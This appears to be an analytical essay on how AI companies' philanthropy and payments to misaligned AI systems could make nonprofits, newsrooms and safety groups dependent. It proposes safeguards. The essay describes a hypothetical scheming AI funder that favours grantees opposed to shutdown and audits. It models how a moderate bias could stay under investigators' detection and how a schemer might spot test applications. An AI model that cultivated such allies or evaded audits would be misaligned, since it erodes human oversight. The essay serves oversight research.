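Money for AI journalism also comes from people who worry about AI. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes a new fund at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement. The fund's first grant is $480,000 for a video podcast about AI at NPR, the American public radio network. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports another $250,000 for NPR. NPR is large enough that it could cope with losing either grant, but the podcast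 might not survive losing its funding, so the people who make it have much more reason than NPR's managers to care what Tarbell thinks.

### Safety groups and Anthropic's share price

AI safety groups could affect the oversight of AI more directly than food banks or most newsrooms could, and many of them rely on one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Most of the money it has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

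One of its grantees is Redwood Research, which proposed the deals with misaligned AI systems described earlier. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood would probably struggle to replace that grant, because few other funders make grants of this size for such work. But the money does not come from OpenAI, so Redwood could publish something that angered OpenAI without risking its main grant.

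Keeping this distance from Anthropic may become harder. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. About half of its employees take part in a donation-matching programme, and the company has matched gifts from early employees three to one. Stan concludes that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the groups that check AI companies will have more money when the companies' shares do well.

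A safety group funded by Anthropic's employees has little reason to withhold a damaging finding just to protect the company's share price. Suppose the group receives $2 million a year from them and publishes a finding that lowers the company's value by 1 percent. If the gifts fall in proportion, the group loses $20,000 a year. It could lose far more if the donors, who may well be proud of the company, dislike the finding and give elsewhere.

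Tofel is less worried about individual donors like these than about companies, because there will be many such donors with different motives. Having many donors helps if one gets annoyed, but much less in a market crash, when a group with ten donors from Anthropic could lose most of its income at once.

Some critics think the safety groups are already compromised. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, charges that Anthropic's allies back organizations that warn about AI's possible harms. The policies Anthropic wants adopted include tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers. Both would help protect Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers.

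The ties are real, but they do not show that money changed anyone's views. Olson notes that Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good. Many people in AI safety come from the same movement, as does Coefficient Giving. They would probably agree about a lot without any grants, so funders seem more likely to have selected people who already shared their views than to have changed anyone's mind. That selection can still mislead the public.

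Alarm about AI also may not help Anthropic, since most of the warnings apply to its models too. A better test is whether these groups criticize Anthropic as readily as they criticize OpenAI. Redwood's experiments with Claude 3 Opus are one point in the groups' favor, because they drew attention to deception by Anthropic's model. But Anthropic's staff took part in that work, so it doesn't show what Redwood would do if the company objected.

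### Has any grantee changed its position?

There seems to be no documented case of a grantee in these programmes dropping or softening criticism of its funder. Nobody seems to have studied AI companies' grants the way Bertrand and colleagues studied corporate grants in general. The evidence so far shows that many organizations are exposed to influence from AI companies and their owners, but it does not show mission drift.

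This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the programmes are too new to have changed much. The OpenAI Foundation started its fund in 2025, and the first Claude Corps fellows were not due until October 2026. At Benefit Watch, the imaginary nonprofit, it took six years for testers to replace investigators. Researchers also have no evidence to find when a newsroom decides not to pursue a story about OpenAI.

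Claude Corps could make a good study possible. If it has more qualified applicants than places, Anthropic will defer some of them to a later cohort. The deferred nonprofits will also have wanted fellows, so they should be fairly similar to the ones that got them first. Researchers could confidentially ask both groups about AI regulation and Anthropic before the first fellows arrive, and again before the deferred nonprofits get theirs. Anthropic plans to measure whether hosts advance their missions and how the fellows' careers develop, but those measures wouldn't show whether hosts had become reluctant to criticize the company.

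## What changes when the funder is an AI system

The donors behind AI companies' giving are people with reputations to protect and fairly well-known opinions. An AI funder might have very little money and goals that nobody knows, and it might be due for replacement within the year. But it could read everything its grantees publish, which no foundation officer has time to do. Some of these differences would make it harder for the AI to gain allies, and others would make it easier.

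### Ten cents a day

An AI system that lives on wages may simply be too poor to matter. *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates how little a developer could pay a misaligned system to keep it from rebelling. In the main example, the system thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success. It also thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51 percent chance that people will really pay it. It values w dollars at

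u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This value is zero for no money and never quite reaches 1, however rich the system gets. Rebellion is therefore worth at most 0.5 to the system. An offer of x dollars is worth 0.51 × u(x), which passes 0.5 when x is a little over $393. If the system discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, $393 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

At this wage, an instance (one running copy of a model) earns $36.50 a year. The table shows how many instances' combined wages would fund an $800,000 grant every year, like the large grant in the earlier worked example.

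| Daily wage per instance | Instances needed |
|---|---|
| 10 cents | About 22,000 |
| $1 | About 2,200 |
| $10 | 220 |
| $1,000 | 3 |

The higher wages are realistic. *Risk-Averse AIs* advises developers to pay tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, partly in case they have misjudged the system and partly because it may deserve the money. A much less risk-averse system would need about $1,000 a day. Even at the minimum, which is about 0.1 percent of what leading developers charge for the same work, a developer with $8 billion in sales would owe its instances about $8 million, enough for ten such grants.

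The instances would have to pool their wages, and whether they would depends on what each one cares about. If every instance cares as much about money going to the others as about its own, pooling is easy, but the developer needs to pay only one of them to satisfy them all. If each cares only about its own money, the developer must pay every instance, but they have little reason to pool it. Developers can't be sure which is true, so the paper recommends paying every instance. If 22,000 instances turn out to care about each other's money, paying them all gives them a fund of $800,000 a year, when paying one of them $36.50 would have been enough.

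A fund that earns 5 percent a year needs $16 million to pay for an $800,000 grant every year indefinitely. The 22,000 instances on 10 cents a day would need about 14 years to save that much, while 100 instances on $1,000 a day would need less than six months.

*Risk-Averse AIs* replies that risk-averse systems would be extremely reluctant to make risky investments. The same should apply to grants meant to buy influence, which are also gambles. A system with the formula above would not swap a certain $394 for a 98 percent chance of unlimited wealth, so it is unlikely to spend its wages on a policy institute that might be useful in ten years. But the system that needs $1,000 a day would give up $800,000 for a 56 percent chance of unlimited wealth. So the systems with enough money for large grants would also be more willing to gamble on influence. Risk aversion also doesn't stop a system from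 funding groups because it likes their work, and some of those groups may become allies anyway.

An AI system that advises a foundation can direct grants without earning wages. If the foundation gives away $50 million a year and follows the advice, the system directs as much money as 1.4 million instances would earn in a year at 10 cents a day. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that AI systems will hold positions like this whether or not they are paid. If so, foundations that follow their advice are a bigger worry than the wages.

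### Hidden goals and obvious ones

Grantees can adjust to a funder's wishes only if they have some idea what those wishes are, which is a problem for an AI system that hides its goals. Suppose a system's real goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, but it poses as a champion of adult literacy. Its grantees will try to please it by teaching more people to read, and may even come to share its apparent views on how to do that, but their work won't produce any paperclips.

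This system would have to rely on choosing its grantees. The renewal model described earlier works even if grantees never guess anything, but a system that only selects is limited to views that organizations already hold. If no literacy charity has an opinion that affects paperclips, the system cannot select for one.

Grantees can still guess part of what a system wants without knowing its ultimate goal. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that almost any goal gives a system reason to survive, acquire resources and avoid modification. A system that has been shut down can't pursue its goal, whether that is making paperclips or teaching people to read. An analyst who knows only that an AI system funds her institute can work out that it would probably rather stay in operation, with fewer restrictions. If she is drafting a report in favor of withdrawing AI models that fail an audit, that is enough for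 her to guess that the funder would prefer a different conclusion. A system that hid its ultimate goal would therefore lose little influence over the questions that matter most for human oversight of AI.

An AI funder would lose that influence if it also hid that it was an AI. If it worked behind the scenes at a foundation, grantees would try to please the foundation's human officers, whose opinions about audits might be quite different from the AI's.

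Grantees may also misjudge what an AI funder wants. Developers try to train AI systems to accept correction, and a system might truthfully tell its grantees that it welcomes criticism of AI, but they might not believe it. An institute could then keep quiet to please a system that would have preferred to hear the criticism. Other grantees might criticize AI more loudly than before, to show that the money had not bought them.

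An AI funder that keeps dropping critics of AI will have trouble hiding its preference. The remaining grantees can see who lost their grants and adjust their behavior, which helps the funder. But journalists and regulators can notice the same pattern.

### Reading everything the grantees publish

A foundation officer with 100 grantees can't read all their reports, let alone their testimony and their staff's blog posts, so she will sometimes misjudge where they stand. An AI system could read all of it before every renewal. The renewal model assumed that the funder always knew which groups were friendly. Suppose instead that it tries to renew 90 percent of friendly groups and 70 percent of opposing ones, but puts some groups in the wrong category:

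| Groups the funder classifies correctly | Friendly groups it renews | Opposing groups it renews | Friendly share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 78% | 55% |
| 80% | 86% | 74% | 65% |
| 95% | 89% | 71% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 75% |

A preference that would barely affect a busy officer's grants could have nearly its full effect on an AI system's. A group that one officer dislikes can usually apply to another foundation, but if both foundations rely on the same model, the same preference may count against the group again.

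On the other hand, an AI funder is much easier to test than a person. Nobody can ask an officer to judge the same application 500 times. Auditors could give an AI system invented applications that differ only in one sentence about the audit law, and count how often it approves each version. They would need about 250 of each version to have a good chance of detecting a gap between renewal rates of 85 and 75 percent. They could run that test in a day.

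A scheming system might recognize which applications are invented and judge those fairly. Its written explanations would not prove much either, because a system that has read everything a group has published can find a real fault in almost any group it wants to drop. But it can't keep its preference out of its real decisions without giving up the benefit, since a critic that keeps its grant can go on criticizing. For a funder that decides on about 50 friendly and 50 opposing groups a year, the table compares how long it would take to detect a preference from real renewals with how long the preference would take to have half its eventual effect.

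| Renewal rates | Decisions needed on each side | Years to detect | Years to half the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 | 1 | 3 |
| 85% and 75% | 250 | 5 | 3 |
| 99% and 97% | 760 | 15 | 34 |

Investigators would probably catch a funder with a strong preference before it had gained much, while one with a very slight preference would have to wait decades for its allies. A moderate preference suits a scheming system best, because it produces much of its effect before investigators have enough evidence to detect it. This assumes that somebody has access to every decision and knows each group's position, which is rarely true of foundations today.

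### A taste for text by other models

An AI system may also favor some applicants without any plan to do so. Language models seem to favor text written by other language models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed five models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models often favor whichever text comes first. A small group of research assistants did a similar task without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often the models and the research assistants chose the description by GPT-4.

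| Items | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Choosing a paper by its abstract is the closest of these tasks to screening grant applications. The research assistants liked GPT-4's abstracts too, so better writing may explain part of the models' preference. Laurito and colleagues attribute the rest to a bias, perhaps a halo effect in which a familiar style makes the content seem better. The human comparison is weak, since only about six people judged each kind of item. The models are also old, all from 2024 or earlier.

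If a foundation had 100 pairs of equally good applications, each with one written by a person and one by a model, it might fund one application from each pair. Reviewers with the same preferences as the research assistants who compared abstracts would fund 39 of the human-written applications, while a screener with the models' preferences would fund only 22. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for the price people would have to pay for access to a good model to avoid this discrimination.

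This bias could help an AI system gain allies if groups that write with AI view AI more favorably. Suppose 80 percent of the groups that write with AI oppose the audit law, compared with 40 percent of those that write without it. Then 64 percent of the human reviewers' grantees would oppose the law, compared with 71 percent of the screener's. The difference would shrink as more applicants used AI. Eventually, almost all the groups still writing without it would be those that refused to use it on principle. There may be few of these, but they probably include some of AI's firmest critics.

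A preference for AI as a subject could last longer. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and startups. Something related to AI appeared in 75 percent of the models' lists of five suggestions, usually in first place. Since this could be good advice, the researchers also asked for numbers they could check. Giving a job an AI-related title raised the models' salary estimates by about 10 percent, although the AI jobs paid only about 3 percent more than closely matched ones. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes award, by about 28 percent more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models showed both biases.

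A screener like this might expect too much from a food bank that wants an AI scheduling system, and too little from one that wants a second van. But it could favor AI as a field without opposing limits on it. A group that campaigns for strict audits of AI models might do very well with such a screener, because it also works on AI. When Claude could name a cause, it picked a center that studies AI safety. None of these experiments tested grants or opinions about regulation, so it is unclear whether a biased screener would weaken the oversight of AI or help to pay for it.

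### When a new model takes over

Six years of grant renewals changed the imaginary nonprofit Benefit Watch, but few AI models stay in service that long. A scheming system that expects to be replaced soon has little reason to cultivate allies unless its successor will want the same things. Nobody knows how reliably goals carry over from one model to the next, and developers could vary the training to make shared goals less likely.

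If an AI funder's preferences change with every model, selection stops consistently favoring the same groups. Suppose that in the renewal model, one version of the AI renews 90 percent of friendly groups and 70 percent of opposing ones, the next reverses those rates, and the two alternate every year. The friendly share of grantees eventually alternates between about 47 and 53 percent, instead of rising to 75 percent.

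Replacing one model with another would not remove biases that most models share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used data from Laurito and colleagues to test whether each of the five models preferred its own writing to the other models' writing. The models preferred their own by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the data would almost certainly have revealed a preference of 5 points. So the models mostly had the same taste, even though they came from four developers. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and has a commercial interest in the answer, but the data are public. Other studies that Żatuchin reviews found that models favor closely related models by 3 to 12 points.

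Replacing the AI model weakens the unplanned version of the argument less than the strategic one. A foundation that switched from one developer's model to another's might keep much the same bias without knowing it had one. Opposition to restrictions on AI would also be useful to almost any successor model, whatever its goals.

If a trust's trustees had a legal duty to carry out an AI system's wishes, they might go on funding its preferred causes for decades after its developer retired it, as trustees do for dead donors. Grantees can also stay changed after the grants end. The NAACP was still fighting segregated schools long after the Garland Fund's money ran out.

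### Three funders, identical grants

Suppose three foundations each let an AI system choose their grantees. Year after year, the three systems fund the same food banks, literacy charities and policy institutes, and drop the same critics of AI. The first system is scheming to gain allies who will oppose its shutdown. The second aims only to help people. The third is merely biased toward applications that sound as if a model wrote them.

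Even a well-meaning system might drop critics of AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could rationally leave people with authority over it in name only, because being overruled hinders a system whatever its goal is. For example, a system may believe that it provides 10,000 more meals a month than any replacement would. It would then expect a month's shutdown to mean 10,000 fewer meals. A grant that made the shutdown 10 percentage points less likely would save an expected 1,000 meals, so the system would make the grant if the same money would otherwise provide fewer than 1,000.

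The grantees of the three systems receive the same money, fill in the same forms and see the same groups lose their grants. If they also believe the same things about their funder, they should change in the same ways, because a funder's motives can affect them only through what it does and what they think of it. An overseer can therefore study how the grants affect policy institutes without first discovering the funder's motive.

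The motive matters more for what happens next. Faced with an imminent shutdown, the schemer might suddenly ask its grantees for help, or move its money to groups that could stop it. The biased system would go on reading applications. Some tests might tell the three apart beforehand:

| Test | Schemer | Well-meaning system | Biased system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a model rewrite the critics' applications | Still drops them | Still drops them | Renews more of them |
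| Convince the system that its replacement would help people more | Keeps protecting itself | Stops protecting itself | Makes the same choices |
| Show it the pattern and ask it to stop | Stops where people are looking | Stops, or argues openly for continuing | Tries to stop, but may still prefer the same style |

The rewriting test is the most reliable of the three, because a bias toward a certain style should show up even if the system knows about the test. In the other two, a scheming system that recognized the test could act like the well-meaning one. Watching how a system spends its own money would expose one that wanted paperclips, but probably not one that wanted friendly policy institutes, because funding them would look like ordinary philanthropy.

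### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people's work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers can't neglect all of them for long, but one that lives on oil revenue needs its taxpayers less and may listen to them less. If AI systems did most of the work, many more governments could be in that position. In Emerson's terms, people's power over an institution equals its dependence on them, so people would lose power even if no AI system planned to take it.

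They also worry that institutions would stop checking one another. People who lose economic influence would normally turn to the government for help, but by then the government might depend more on AI companies than on its citizens.

Something similar could happen inside a single grantee. The nonprofit in the earlier example gets $600,000, or 30 percent, of its $2 million budget from members. If an AI funder added $1.2 million a year, the members' share would fall to less than 19 percent, even if none of them left. The nonprofit could then annoy its members with less risk to its budget. If it also replaced its analysts with AI systems, it would lose the people who might refuse to sign a dishonest report.

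Competition could push nonprofits in this direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. Such teams may win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. Grant applications could be an early example, since charities that write with AI can submit more of them.

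People may also find an AI funder too useful to switch off. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organization can keep the legal right and the technical means to stop a system, yet hesitate because it has no workable alternative. Suppose a foundation uses a system that directs $50 million in grants a year. Pausing it for a six-month investigation might delay $25 million, and grantees with only a month's savings would start laying people off. Knowing this, the foundation might hesitate to pause the system even if no grantee lobbied for it.

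Critics doubt that people would let this happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening, organize and fight back, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. If a newspaper revealed that an AI system funded half the policy institutes that testified against audits, their testimony would lose much of its credibility, and donors might rush to support the other side.

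*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts gradual disempowerment at about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It argues that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned system might do better. A foundation whose officers fund their friends, for example, might well improve if a fair-minded system took over. The paper also suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. Norway offers some support for this optimism, because its government still answers to voters even though oil revenue means it could rely much less on their taxes.

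These are good reasons to doubt that whole societies would slide into powerlessness without a struggle, but they are less reassuring about grants. Very few people would notice that a policy institute had lost its funding, whereas millions would notice losing their jobs to AI. Aligned systems might choose grantees better than people do, but the three identical funders show how hard it could be to tell whether a system was aligned. People can respond to a problem as it emerges only if somebody tells them about it, and that job would fall largely to newsrooms, auditors and policy institutes, some of which might by then depend on the AI funder's grants.

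## How grantees and the designers of AI payments can limit dependence

A newsroom or policy institute that already relies on an AI funder has a lot to lose by warning people about that funder. Dependence would be easier to limit before the grants become important. Grantees can do part of this, and the people who design payments to AI systems can do more.

Emerson thought that unequal relationships tend to be unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its power and the weaker one then looks for relief. He described four "balancing operations" that make the two sides more equal. A grantee can:

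1. want the funder's money less
2. find similar money elsewhere
3. make the funder want more of what the grantee offers
4. leave the funder with fewer alternatives, usually by joining forces with other grantees.

The list omits cost reduction because a grantee that changes its values to suit the funder is still just as dependent. Emerson's theory does not predict which operation a grantee will choose, since that depends on the grantee's circumstances.

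### Savings and flexible costs

The simplest way for a nonprofit to depend less on a grant is to save. If the earlier nonprofit, with a $2.0 million budget and one grant of $800,000, saved 5 percent of its budget every year, it would need eight years to build a reserve that could replace that grant for one year. During those eight years, it would have $100,000 less to spend on its work each year, and it could not save money from restricted grants.

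A grantee can keep its costs flexible instead of building savings. The Scottish charity East, which brings performing arts to hospitals, has few fixed commitments and hires independent contractors, so its costs fall when its grants do. This shifts the risk to the contractors, who lose work when grants fall.

Savings may not be enough to protect a charity's mission. Of the four charities that Henderson and Lambert studied, only South drifted from its mission, although its reserves were larger than its own policy required, its rent was low and it paid staff by the hour. North kept its mission with smaller reserves than its policy required and substantial commitments to salaries and leases. Four cases can't show that reserves are useless, but South's desire to grow probably mattered more, because a charity that wants to keep expanding can use another grant even when its reserves are large.

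### More funders

Henderson and Lambert cite several studies of nonprofits that spread their income over more sources. Carroll and Stater found in 2009 that this made nonprofits more financially stable. Froelich concluded in 1999 that nonprofits had moved away from relying on one kind of income to become less vulnerable. She also concluded that the new sources brought constraints and management work that took resources from their missions. A 2016 study found that changing the mix of income can make fundraising less efficient. These studies don't show that nonprofits with more funders speak more freely, since one with ten cautious funders might be financially secure and still say very little.

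There may also be too few funders for all charities to follow the advice to find more at once, though a single charity can. Henderson and Lambert count 174 organizations in Scotland that give charities more than £5,000 a year, and 8,321 active mid-size charities, or about 48 charities for each funder.

A stricter approach is to cap any one funder's share of the budget. Suppose the $2.0 million nonprofit sets the cap at 20 percent. Its other income is $1.2 million, so it could accept only $300,000 of the $800,000 grant, a fifth of the resulting $1.5 million budget. It would have to turn down $500,000 and lose about five of its twenty employees. Few boards would agree to that to avoid a risk that might never materialize. The cap is much easier for a nonprofit to adopt before it has spent the money.

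A cap on each funder's share also gives little protection if the funders all use the same AI model. If a nonprofit has $200,000 grants from five funders and one model recommends all five, a single bias in that model could cost it $1 million. A nonprofit should therefore ask its funders how they make decisions, as well as keeping track of how many it has.

### Standing and joint bargaining

A grantee can also try to make the funder need it. Emerson pointed out that prestige works well for this because people value it highly and it is easy to give. That is why museums name wings after donors. But an AI funder that hides its role can't have its name on a building, and one that cares only about outcomes might not want it there.

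An AI funder with an interest in policy would want a grantee's credibility, so a respected group that audits AI models would have some bargaining power over the funder. But that credibility would also make the group a more valuable ally, giving the funder more reason to cultivate it.

Grantees can limit their dependence by bargaining together. If a funder gives away $50 million a year and one nonprofit refuses an $800,000 grant over a new condition, the funder has to find another use for 1.6 percent of that money. If 25 nonprofits refuse grants that size together, it has to find another use for 40 percent. Emerson compared this kind of coalition to organized labor. As with a strike, the funder can replace the whole group if enough other nonprofits are willing to accept its terms.

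Joint action by grantees is also hard to organize. Henderson and Lambert found that charities in Scotland did not know who else had applied to a funder or what the funder's priorities were in that round. *Lessons from Resource Dependence Theory for Contemporary Public and Nonprofit Management* (Malatesta and Smith, 2014) discusses mergers and alliances as ways to secure resources, and stresses that managers should consider the costs of coordination. If two policy institutes merge, they no longer compete for the same grant, but a funder that drops the merged institute harms both staffs at once.

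A coalition can also restrict its own members. Emerson saw a group's norms as demands that its members jointly make of each other. If 25 grantees agree to speak publicly only as a group, one that wants to criticize the funder harshly may have to persuade the other 24.

### When donors in Lebanon changed their minds

Nonprofits' connections with other grantees may help them even without a formal coalition. The Strategic Response Model predicts how a nonprofit will respond when a donor changes what it wants to fund, based on how much the nonprofit depends on the donor and how central it is in the network of the donor's grantees. *Testing the Strategic Response Model to Show Joint Effect of Resource Dependency* (AbouAssi and Tschirhart, 2022) applied the model to 49 environmental nonprofits in Lebanon after two Western aid agencies shifted their money away from the environment.

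In the model, a nonprofit can respond in four ways. It can stop seeking the donor's money (exit), bargain (voice), change its work to suit the donor while trying to protect its mission (adjustment), or do whatever the donor wants without considering alternatives (loyalty). The researchers counted a proposal as voice if it fitted the donor's new interests but still concerned the environment, and as adjustment if it had no environmental component.

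Most of the nonprofits had received money from both donors, so there were 91 responses. The table counts a nonprofit as highly dependent if the donor provided more than half of its outside funding.

| Dependence | Position among grantees | Predicted response | Exit | Voice | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | Exit | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Low | Strong | Voice | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| High | Weak | Adjustment | 5 | 3 | 28 |
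| High | Strong | Loyalty | 3 | 11 | 4 |

Highly dependent nonprofits dropped the environment from their proposals in 32 of 54 cases, compared with 6 of 37 for other nonprofits. But their connections seemed to matter about as much as their dependence. Among the highly dependent, those whose connections put them in a weak position dropped the environment in 28 of 36 cases, compared with 4 of 18 for those in a strong position.

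The model's predictions were least accurate for highly dependent nonprofits with a strong position. It predicted loyalty, but the researchers found none, and most of these nonprofits bargained. AbouAssi and Tschirhart suggest that loyalty may occur only at the extremes of dependence and centrality. Connections might still let a grantee bargain with a main funder it can't replace.

The evidence is limited because nonprofits that bargain well may also be good at finding partners. The result also depends on how the researchers measured dependence. When they used the number of donors instead, nonprofits with high dependence and a strong position were as likely to adjust as to bargain. Both donors also changed their priorities openly, and a grantee can't easily bargain over a preference that its funder never mentions. And if Koch and colleagues are right about networks, the partners who help a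 grantee resist one demand could still influence its mission.

### Do long, unrestricted grants set grantees free?

A five-year, unrestricted grant would help an organization plan. East's chair said that the charity could agree on a programme with a partner only as far ahead as its funding lasted. But such a grant may not be enough to remedy dependence. Henderson and Lambert report that grants in Scotland often last three to five years, and that many funders then prefer something new to a longstanding project.

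Long grants also slow selection. In the earlier renewal model, a funder renews 90 percent of friendly groups and 70 percent of opposing ones each year. An opposing group that starts with a one-year grant has only a 24 percent chance of still being funded in the fifth year. With a five-year grant, its funding that year is guaranteed. But if the funder applies the same renewal rates every five years, friendly groups still end up with 75 percent of the grants, although it takes about 15 years instead of about three before the shift is half complete.

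Staff on a long grant would probably worry less about the funder's opinion in the first year than in the last. Researchers could test this by comparing what grantees publish about their funders early and late in a grant. If grantees publish less criticism as renewal approaches, long grants only delay anticipatory compliance.

How dependent a grantee becomes is mostly a matter of what it does with the money. Suppose a nonprofit that raises $1 million a year gets another $500,000 a year for five years. If it spends all of the grant on permanent staff, it will lose a third of its budget when the grant ends, after five years of getting used to the larger size. If it saves $100,000 a year instead, it will have enough to replace the grant for one year while it looks for other money. Usually only an unrestricted grant would allow it to save this way.

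Long, unrestricted grants can free a cautious organization from dependence on its funder but make an ambitious one more dependent. A funder can encourage caution by announcing at the start that it will not renew the grant, if grantees believe it.

### Rules for an AI system's giving

Under the deals that Redwood Research proposes, an AI system could spend its payment on anything that isn't harmful. That rule would stop the system from buying weapons, but it would allow dozens of grants to respectable policy institutes. Preventing the system from gaining allies through such grants would also require rules about how it chooses grantees.

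Some of these rules mainly affect anticipation by grantees, and others mainly affect selection by the system:

| Rule | Effect on anticipation | Effect on selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single grants only | Removes the fear of losing a renewal | Prevents selection at renewal, but not in the first choice |
| A fixed list of recipients | Little, if recipients compete for shares | Limits it to the list |
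| A lottery among qualified applicants | Removes most of it if people set the qualifications | Removes most of it if people set the qualifications |
| A pooled fund that hides the source | Removes it while the secret lasts | None, if the system still picks grantees |
| People decide on renewals | Grantees try to please those people instead | Prevents selection at renewal if people judge for themselves |
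| Published records and portfolio checks | May increase it | Makes it easier to detect |

Limiting each organization to one grant is the easiest of these rules to adopt. A grantee that knows it will never get another grant has little reason to please the system once the money arrives. But applicants can still tailor their proposals to what they think the system favors, and the system can still choose only friendly groups. With enough money for new grants every year, it could support a long series of them without renewing any grants.

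A lottery for single grants handles this better. Suppose equal numbers of friendly and opposing groups apply. If people decide who qualifies and treat both sides alike, about half of the winners will be friendly. If the AI system decides, and qualifies 90 percent of friendly applicants and 70 percent of opposing ones, about 56 percent of the winners will be friendly. Without renewals, that bias can't build up to 75 percent. However, a lottery gives as much to a barely adequate charity as to an excellent one.

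A fixed list of recipients could leave out every organization with influence over AI, such as auditors, policy institutes and newsrooms. Even if the system made allies of every food bank on the list, it would gain little from them. But this rule would have blocked Claude's gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and AI safety research could lose useful funding. The rule would also be hard to apply in some cases, such as a university using a malaria research grant to free up money for its AI policy institute.

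A pooled fund combines money from many donors. If an AI system could choose only the cause its share supports, such as adult literacy, and the fund's staff chose the organizations, grantees would have no reason to please the system and it couldn't drop its critics. This is probably the best arrangement, because it mostly blocks both processes and still lets the system help a cause it values. If the system secretly picked the organizations too, the pool would be worse than open grants, because the selection would be harder for outsiders to see.

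Reviewers who decide on renewals need to reach their own view before they see the AI system's recommendation. Otherwise they may just approve it, especially if they have a hundred files to get through. Grantees may still adjust to please the reviewers, but reviewers can differ from one another and from the AI system.

Checking a funder's whole portfolio can catch patterns that no single grant reveals. By the earlier calculation, detecting a moderate preference could take five years of one funder's records. If five foundations of the same size used the same model and shared their records, an investigator could have enough evidence in one year.

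### Who should know where the money came from?

Funding disclosures help officials decide how much weight to give what grantees tell them. Suppose an official thinks a proposed audit law is equally likely to be good or bad, and independent institutes judge such laws correctly 80 percent of the time. If one of them opposes the law, she should raise her estimate that the law is bad from 50 to 80 percent. If a captive institute, which would oppose the law anyway to please its funder, does so, her estimate should not change. If half of all institutes are captive and she can't tell which, she should move to 60 percent whenever any institute opposes the law, which gives the captive institutes too much weight and the independent ones too little.

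Knowing who funds each institute would help someone seeking advice tell honest institutes from those swayed by their funders, though not perfectly, since many institutes that take money stay honest. If she ignored every institute with a grant from an AI funder, she would lose some good advice too.

Disclosure is less useful if grants only help organizations afford to say what they already believe. Bertrand and colleagues argue in a 2020 version of *Hall of Mirrors* that such grants can still distort policy. The official could not learn from a list of grants about sincere supporters of the law who couldn't afford to comment. She would need to know which other groups had looked at the law, or ask some of them herself.

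Publicity can also discourage nonprofits from doing favors for a funder. Bertrand and colleagues mention that the gay rights group GLAAD and a homeless shelter commented on AT&T's planned merger with T-Mobile soon after receiving grants from AT&T's foundation. Neither told the regulator about the money. After the press reported GLAAD's support for the merger and its funding from AT&T, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned, which presumably made other nonprofits' boards more cautious.

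But disclosure also lets grantees know whom to please. An analyst would know less about this if the money came from a pool and she knew only that some of the donors were people and others were AI systems. A published list of refusals is even more informative, because grantees can learn from it what the funder dislikes.

Combining disclosure with other rules can reduce this problem. Revealing the source of a one-time grant does little harm, since the grantee has no renewal to protect. For recurring grants, the funder could report each refusal to an independent auditor and publish only totals. Organizations that advise legislators or audit AI models should probably disclose AI funding even if this makes some of them more cautious, because officials rely on their independence. The case for disclosure is weaker for a food bank that never comments on policy.

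### Would an AI system accept these limits?

The payments are supposed to give a misaligned system a reason to cooperate, but every limit on them makes them less valuable to the system. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* classifies payments by how freely the system can spend them and how much long-term influence they give it. The paper predicts that most systems will prefer more freedom, because unrestricted money helps with almost any goal. More influence should appeal to ambitious systems that care about the long run. People would most want to make deals with these ambitious systems, even though they would least want them to have allies.

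Limits on how an AI system can spend its payment can raise the amount people must offer, and the amount rises further if the system doubts that it will be paid. Suppose a system would accept a guaranteed $100,000 to spend freely. If spending limits make each dollar worth half as much to it, people must offer $200,000. If it also thinks they are only 50 percent likely to keep their word, they must offer $400,000, assuming it doesn't mind risk. If the rules exclude the only thing it wants, no amount will be enough.

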